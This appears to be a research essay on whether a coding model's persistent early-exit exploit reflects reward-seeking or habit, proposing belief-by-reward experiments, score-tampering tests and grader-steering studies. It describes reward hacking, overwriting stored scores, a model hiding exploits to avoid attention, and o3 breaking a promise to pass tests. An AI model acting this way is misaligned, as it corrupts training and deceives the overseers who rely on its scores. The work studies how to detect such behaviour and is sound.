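
A model that seeks reward on the episode and one that seeks return on the action behave identically when the only reward comes at the end, but they can differ on a long task with several rewards. Suppose an exploit earns 1 immediately, and the correction adds a penalty of 2 at the end of the task, 20 steps later. The model that seeks reward on the episode loses 1 overall by using the exploit, so it should stop. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the penalty is worth only about 0.24 when the model chooses the exploit, so the model that seeks return on the action still gains about 0.76 and keeps using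 it.

Training that used the same discount would also keep reinforcing the exploit, so a model with a plain habit would persist too. Developers might attribute this to slow extinction when the discount had made their correction too weak.

An influence-seeker might give up even exploits that still earn reward, to avoid attention. It would then show no search or tampering, as the heuristic account predicts for a model whose old habit has died out. The two models would behave differently only where the influence-seeker thought an exploit would help it stay in use, or where nobody could remove it any more.

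Mallen also describes a model that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has learned that users want whatever gets rewarded. If it were told that the strict grader rejects early exits, it would conclude that users dislike them and stop exiting early. It should also stop if users convincingly say they dislike early exits, even if the old grader still rewards exiting early, whereas a true reward-seeker would continue. Training can produce this belief directly. When an honest model loses reward for refusing to exploit a faulty test, the update might change what it thinks its developers want without changing its wish to help.

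### When a broad heuristic is reward-seeking

If a heuristic becomes broad enough, contrasting it with reward-seeking may no longer make sense. Højmark and colleagues define a reward-seeker as a model whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. A model that identifies what any grader rewards, and changes its behaviour when the grader changes, meets this definition even if training produced that behaviour by reinforcing a habit. Mallen similarly applies much of his analysis of reward-seekers to models with only "a heuristic sense of scoring well on the task".

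*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* supports this answer with an even looser definition of motivation. It counts a model as seeking X if the model behaves as though it picks actions it believes will lead to X. This definition concerns inputs and outputs, so it doesn't require a separate part of the network that wants anything. On this view, Turner's account of how reward strengthens computations explains how reward-seeking arises and is no reason to deny that a model has it.

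The objection is that such a definition admits too much. The same essay acknowledges that any behaviour can count as seeking something, because one can always say the model seeks to perform the action it performs. Requiring the behaviour to be useful in many environments doesn't solve the problem either. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic meets that requirement, yet nobody would call it reward-seeking. A heuristic such as "make the tests pass" could be just as widespread and still be about tests rather than reward.

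On this second answer, the model is a reward-seeker only if it still tracks reward when reward no longer coincides with its usual signs. A model that wanted the tests to pass would gain nothing by overwriting its stored score while they still failed, and neither would a model that only wanted a high score from the unaltered grader.

The looser definition seems better for predicting what happens after an announced correction, since a model with the broad heuristic and a model that aims at reward would both read the new rules and adapt. The stricter definition matters for tampering, where the two models would choose differently. The heuristic could be extended to cover tampering by adding "and if the score can be changed directly, change it". But if the model then changed scores stored in places it had never seen, by methods that no training had rewarded, calling this a heuristic would explain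 little.

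## Experiments that could separate the two accounts

Beigi and colleagues changed a model's reward without telling it. Højmark and colleagues told models about a reward but left it unchanged. To find out what keeps an established exploit going, researchers would need to do both to copies of the same model. The method psychologists used to solve a similar problem with rats is a good starting point.

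### Rats and spoiled food

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food, or because the lever has come to trigger the movement. Adams and Dickinson separated these possibilities with outcome devaluation, which makes the reward unattractive after the animal has learned to work for it. In an early experiment described in *Investigating habits*, Adams trained animals on a simple task of this kind, then gave them an aversion to the reward by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. He returned them to the task, but their responses no longer produced any reward.

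The test must withhold the food because otherwise each unpleasant mouthful could teach the rat to press less, weakening even an automatic response. When no food comes, the aversion can reduce pressing only if the rat already knows that pressing leads to the food it no longer wants. Moderately trained rats did press less.

*Stimulus control of habits* reports an experiment in which this precaution mattered. Rats with an aversion to the food pressed about as much as other rats while no food came, but less than the others once pressing delivered food again. Researchers who had run only the rewarded test could have mistaken a habit for a deliberate choice.

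Longer training tends to make rats less sensitive to devaluation, as Bouton's review and *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* report. But in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it after drinking some beforehand.

### The search for habits in people

Researchers have had much more trouble producing habits in people. In a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, participants pressed keys to earn two foods, then ate one of them until it lost its appeal. Those with one day of practice pressed less for that food, while those with three days kept pressing for it. But *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) lists three later studies that failed to reproduce the result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*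 (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits.

In two of the failed replications, most participants ignored the devaluation after only one day of practice, and the researchers concluded that the task created habits very quickly. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the food, perhaps because they hadn't eaten enough to be full or meant to save their winnings for later.

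To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the food with money and devalued one outcome by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of practice produced no more habitual responding than one day, and most participants adjusted to the change. Those who persisted were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. The researchers also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies and again found more persistence where the devaluation had been less effective.

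A reward-seeker that hasn't registered that its reward was corrected would look habitual for the same reason. The earlier studies had checked that the food became less appealing on average, but it may not have become less appealing to everyone. Researchers working with models should therefore check whether each model they finetune believes the reward was corrected.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people acted out of habit when they had to respond quickly, but acted on their goals when they had longer to prepare. A rough counterpart for a language model is having to answer without writing any reasoning first. If a coding model stopped exiting early when it could reason but still did so when it couldn't, that would suggest a habit that deliberation can override. However, the model might also exit early because it needs to reason to recall what it learned about the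 grader.

### Changing the value or the contingency

*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines goal-directed action as combining knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the result. Devaluation changes only the value. When developers patch a grader, reward presumably has the same value to a reward-seeker as before, but early exits no longer produce it. The patch therefore changes the contingency, the relation between the action and its outcome.

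Animal researchers can change a contingency by delivering food whether or not the animal presses, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, went further and reversed the contingency. During training, their participants earned a reward 60% of the time when they pressed a key and never when they didn't. In the test, pressing still earned a reward 60% of the time, but not pressing earned one 90% of the time.

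In the first of their three experiments, participants practised one response in 24 two-minute blocks and another in 6. They made the more practised response in about 90% of the available one-second windows during training and 38% during the test. The rate for the less practised response fell from 88% to 36%. None of the three experiments showed that extra practice made people more persistent.

Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which rats with damage to hippocampal structures stopped responding to a changed contingency but still responded to devaluation. We therefore shouldn't assume that a model would respond to news about its grader the same way it would respond to losing interest in reward.

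Molinero and colleagues' participants discovered the new contingency by playing under it, so the test itself could have taught them to stop. With a language model, researchers can use documents to change the model's beliefs about the contingency, then measure its behaviour before it receives any new reward. This combines the kind of change Molinero and colleagues made with Adams's precaution of testing without reward.

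### Crossing belief with reward

The experiment would begin with a coding model that has learned to exit early on 90% of exercises. Some copies read invented documents saying that a strict grader has replaced the old one and rejects any program containing an early exit. Other copies read matched documents saying that the developers considered the strict grader but kept the old one. The documents specify "any program containing an early exit" because the model could otherwise hedge by exiting only when it detects pytest.

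The researchers then measure how often each copy exits early, without showing it scores or test output. Next, half of each group trains on the old grader and half on the strict one, regardless of what the copies have read. After a fixed amount of training, the researchers measure the early-exit rate again. The old pytest file stays in the working directory throughout, so the visible cues are the same for every copy.

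This design adds two cases that rarely arise in practice, one where the model wrongly believes the reward has been patched and one where it is unaware of a real patch.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that honest work always earns partial credit of 0.5, while an early exit earns 1 from the old grader and 0 from the strict one. Training lasts just long enough to reduce the early-exit rate of a plain habit from 90% to 50% under the GRPO version of the extinction equation. The same equation gives the other rates after training. A reward-seeker that believes the grader has been patched starts with an early-exit rate of 5%. In the mixture, the expectation of reward adds 3 to the log-odds of exiting early, as in the earlier example of mixed motives.

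| What the documents say | Real grader | Reward-seeker or broad heuristic | Narrow habit | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw remains | Old | 90% → 97% | 90% → 97% | 90% → 97% |
| The flaw remains | Strict | 90% → 50% | 90% → 50% | 90% → 50% |
| The flaw is patched | Old | 5% → 20% | 90% → 97% | 31% → 84% |
| The flaw is patched | Strict | 5% → 2% | 90% → 50% | 31% → 7% |

The predictions diverge most clearly before training, when the copies differ only in which documents they have read. The narrow habit continues at 90% whichever documents the copy has read, while the reward-seeker's rate depends almost entirely on them. In the third row, the reward-seeker gives up an exploit that would still have earned full reward, which neither a narrow habit nor the update rule can explain.

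The later measurements show how strongly reward itself drives the behaviour. In the mixture, early exits fall to 31% after news of a patch but climb back to 84% if they are still rewarded. The equation also omits the possibility that training corrects a false belief, which could help distinguish a reward-seeker. After such a correction, a reward-seeker's rate of early exits could fall well below 50% if it hadn't known about a real patch, or rise well above 20% if it had believed in an imaginary one.

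The broad heuristic shares a column with reward-seeking because both lead the model to adapt its behavior to what it thinks the grader checks. A model with a heuristic of making the visible test file report success should match the figures for the narrow habit, because the file is present in all four cases.

Repeating the design with copies taken at different stages of the flawed training would test the effect of practice. The longer rats are trained on an action, the less its outcome usually influences whether they do it. In o3, beliefs about the grader influenced behavior more as training went on, but the researchers measured this mainly on stylistic choices that training had no obvious reason to reinforce. An entrenched exploit might become less sensitive to the grader, as in the rats, even while the model's other behavior became more sensitive. Comparing the copies' exploit rates in log-odds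 would keep a starting rate of 99% from hiding an effect.

### More models or more exercises

A researcher could test one copy on thousands of exercises and obtain a very precise exit rate. That rate might still be unusual, because another model trained in the same way could have learned something else. If M models each attempt n exercises, the standard error of their average exit rate is approximately

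√(s² / M + p(1 − p) / (Mn))

Here p is the average rate and s is the standard deviation of the models' true rates. Testing more exercises reduces only the second term, while training more models reduces both.

Suppose p is 0.5 and s is 0.15. Testing one model on 300 exercises gives a standard error of 15.3 percentage points, and testing it on 10,000 lowers this only to 15.0. With 300 attempts in total, testing five models on 60 exercises each gives a standard error of 7.3 points, and testing ten models on 30 each gives 5.6.

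The models also have to come from separate reinforcement learning runs. Finetuning ten copies from one run would show how reliably the documents work, but every copy would inherit whatever motive that run produced. The text-game experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that this could matter a great deal, since most of their runs learned to switch tools either everywhere or nowhere.

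Højmark and colleagues estimated each promise-breaking rate from about 300 samples, so the rates are fairly precise for the finetuned o3 models. But they are much weaker evidence of how a second run of o3's training would have turned out.

A practical compromise would be to repeat the original flawed training six times and take four copies from each run, one for each row of the table. Comparing copies within a run removes differences between runs that affect all four equally. If the documents had no effect, the copy that read about a patch would have the lower exit rate in all six runs about one time in 64. This assumes that there are no ties and that chance favours neither copy.

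### Three extensions

A model might respond to news about early exits because its training taught it something specific about exit codes. Researchers could check this with an exploit from an unrelated family, which the model has never practised. For example, some copies could read that the grader for a summarising task gives full marks to any summary that compliments the reader, while others read that it deducts marks for compliments. A model with a collection of practised coding tricks has no reason to compliment the reader in either case, but a reward-seeker should do so only where it expects compliments to earn marks.

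This test needs a comparison model that went through the same coding exercises under a strict grader from the start. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader on coding style, so the former hacker's response to the documents would show an effect of learning to exploit graders only if it were larger than the comparison model's.

The documents might instead become another cue attached to pytest exercises. The contest exercise and database script described earlier would help test this. If the model exits early only on the unfamiliar database script, where it expects the exploit to pass, resemblance to its old exercises can't explain its behaviour.

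Neither extension distinguishes a model that wants reward from one that wants to satisfy graders as their developers wrote them. To test for this difference, the researchers could add a version of Turner's choice between reward and the task. On an exercise it can solve, the model can either submit a working program that won't count towards its reward, or leave the exercise unsolved and overwrite a stored score. For one set of copies, the documents say that training uses the stored score, and for the other, that the score is only for display.

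A model that wants to complete the task, or to earn a high score from an unaltered grader, should leave the stored value alone in both cases. A model with a habit of changing anything labelled "score" should overwrite it in both. Only a model that acts for the sake of reward has a clear reason to overwrite the score when it counts and leave it alone when it doesn't. Like Turner's test, this one requires that the model's earlier training never rewarded tampering.

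### Obedience and disbelief

Documents about a strict grader also suggest what the developers want, so a model that stops exiting early after reading them may be obeying the developers rather than seeking reward. To separate the two, some copies of the model should read documents saying that the developers object to early exits but the old grader still accepts them. Other copies should read that the developers don't mind early exits but the strict grader rejects them. An obedient model would stop in the first case, and a reward-seeker would stop in the second. This applies Højmark and colleagues' method of putting the grader in conflict with another party. It should also identify a model that uses what the grader accepts only as a guide to what people want.

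The opposite problem is a model that reads the documents but doesn't believe them or fails to apply them. Højmark and colleagues searched their transcripts for doubts about the implanted facts and found no clear instances. But a model can accept a claim about graders in general and still think it doesn't apply to the current exercise. In one transcript from the late o3 checkpoint, the model recalled a passage saying that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that an honest answer would fail the tests it had been given, concluded that this couldn't be the evaluation the passage described, and broke its promise.

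A useful check would be to add a second claim to the same documents, such as a new preference for double quotation marks. If the model adopts double quotation marks but keeps exiting early, it has probably learned what the documents say, and the exploit has persisted despite that. If neither behaviour changes, the experiment provides little evidence about the exploit.

This check could make persistence stronger evidence for a narrow habit. Suppose the documents take hold in two out of three reward-seekers, and a reward-seeker that believes them stops exiting early 90% of the time. A reward-seeker would then keep exiting early in 40% of experiments. If a model with a narrow habit would do so in 95%, persistence is about 2.4 times as likely from the habit as from reward-seeking. Once the quotation marks have confirmed the belief, a reward-seeker would keep exiting early only 10% of the time,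 and the ratio rises to 9.5.

Finetuning could also damage the model. Højmark and colleagues discarded answers that ended in garbled text, and they did not broadly compare the original and finetuned models on unrelated tasks. In this experiment, the researchers should ask each copy to write an early exit. If a copy can't, the absence of early exits in its other answers doesn't show whether it still has a reason to write them.

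### Suspicion of a test and unreliable reasoning

A model that suspects a test might behave well for reasons unrelated to the patch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which the model found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a drug, with no pharmacist on duty. The model called the situation "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the evaluation would be.

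Anthropic measured such awareness in three main ways: looking for known patterns in the model's activations, translating activations into written descriptions, and asking the model afterwards how artificial the situation seemed. Each method distinguished tests from real use, but their results correlated only weakly. Tests based on real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion.

The four-way design partly protects against this problem because all the copies attempt the same exercises. Suspicion that lowers every copy's exit rate equally won't create a difference between them. But documents about a strict grader could make the model more suspicious than documents about the old grader, so the researchers would need to measure suspicion in each group. Trying to remove suspicion altogether would be risky, because a reward-seeker's suspicion that it is being tested is partly a belief about who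 is scoring its work, and the experiment is meant to vary that belief.

A model's written reasoning can't settle which account is right. On Højmark and colleagues' targeted evaluations, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at graders in 39% to 42%. Anthropic describes a coding agent that found a finished solution in a project's history, followed it and justified its choice as ordinary engineering. Translations of the agent's activations into text instead described reasoning that had to look like good practice. Such translations can also be wrong, so how a model behaves under different beliefs should remain the main evidence.

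### Suppressing the idea of a grader

Anthropic also tried directly changing the model's internal representation of its grader. The researchers used an unreleased version of Claude Mythos 5 and focused on coding environments where they thought the model was more likely to exploit another model acting as judge. There, the model's activations often suggested an awareness of grading that it didn't mention. Usually this was only a passive expectation of being graded, but sometimes the model seemed to be choosing its actions to satisfy the grader. Both kinds became more common during training.

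To suppress this awareness, the researchers compared the model's activations on a plain statement that the assistant is writing code with its activations on three longer statements. One added that the assistant was in training and would be graded, and the other two added that it was exploiting a judge model. Each comparison gave a direction in the model's activations. The researchers steered the model away from one direction at a time while it worked, weakly enough that its output quality hardly dropped. As a control, they used a direction derived from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving.

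They counted three habits of presentation:

- describing minor decisions as judgment calls;
- drawing attention to its own good conduct;
- declaring that it had followed the user's instructions.

Steering away from grader awareness made these habits less common. It also lowered the part of the reward that depended on the model's behaviour, and the direction most specific to exploiting a judge lowered it most. The effects were mainly superficial. The content of the solutions and their implementation seemed largely unaffected, although the researchers did not quantify this. They also saw no egregious increase in misaligned behaviour.

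These results are evidence that a representation of the grader helps cause some rewarded behaviour. They fit the reward-seeking account, but they could also come from habits triggered by signs of grading. The steering suppresses the idea that a grader is present but doesn't change what the model thinks the grader wants, so it would also weaken a habit of announcing good conduct whenever the situation looks like training.

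Another Anthropic experiment makes the habit explanation more plausible. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the habits of presentation became less common but measured grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the prompts must also influence these habits. In transcripts of real use within the company, the model showed little grader awareness.

Steering experiments also need controls. In a related experiment on awareness of being tested, Anthropic found that steering with meaningless control directions also affected misaligned behaviour, sometimes about as much as the most effective intended direction. A change in behaviour is therefore only weak evidence about a particular concept unless it is clearly larger than the change control directions produce.

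Anthropic proposes, but did not run, an experiment that steers a model towards grader awareness and checks whether its behaviour becomes more exploitative. Researchers could also combine steering with the four-way design. If news of the patch changes the model's behaviour through its representation of the grader, suppressing that representation should shrink the difference between copies that read about a patch and copies that didn't. If the behaviour is a narrow habit, the copies would not differ even without steering.

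### Which tests to run first

The table ranks the tests by how much we would probably learn from each, taking into account how likely it is to give a clear answer.

| Test | A positive result would count against | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief crossed with reward, with a check that the belief took hold | A narrow habit of exiting early | Reward-seeking or a broad heuristic |
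| 2. An unfamiliar exploit, used only where the model expects it to pay | A collection of practised tricks | Reward-seeking or a general habit of satisfying graders |
| 3. Reward without the task against the task without reward | A wish to complete the task or to satisfy an unaltered grader | Terminal or instrumental reward-seeking |
| 4. Resemblance to training against belief about the grader | A habit tied to familiar contexts | Reward-seeking or a broad heuristic |
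| 5. Suppressing the representation of the grader | The view that this representation has no effect | Reward-seeking or habits triggered by signs of grading |
| 6. The speed of extinction or relearning | Very little | Either account |

The belief-by-reward experiment ranks first because either outcome would be informative once researchers have confirmed that the model holds the belief. The test that has the model choose between reward and the task could reveal more than any other if the model chose reward, but a refusal would be as hard to interpret as in Turner's test. The test of resemblance against belief ranks fourth because it would add little for a model that had already ignored the news of a patch.

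Some motives would still look alike after all six tests. Researchers would need tasks with several rewards to distinguish a model that seeks reward over the whole episode from one that seeks the return on each action. They could mistake a cautious influence-seeker for a model whose old habit had died out. The tests may also be unable to distinguish reward-seeking from a sufficiently broad habit of finding out what earns reward and doing it.

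Outcome devaluation in its original sense might help separate terminal from instrumental reward-seekers. The documents could say that the developers will delete the model and all its copies after the training run, however well they score. An instrumental reward-seeker that wanted reward to protect its goals from modification would lose its reason to exit early, while a terminal one would still want the reward. A habit of exiting early would also persist, so this test would be useful only with a model that had already changed its behaviour in response to news about the grader.
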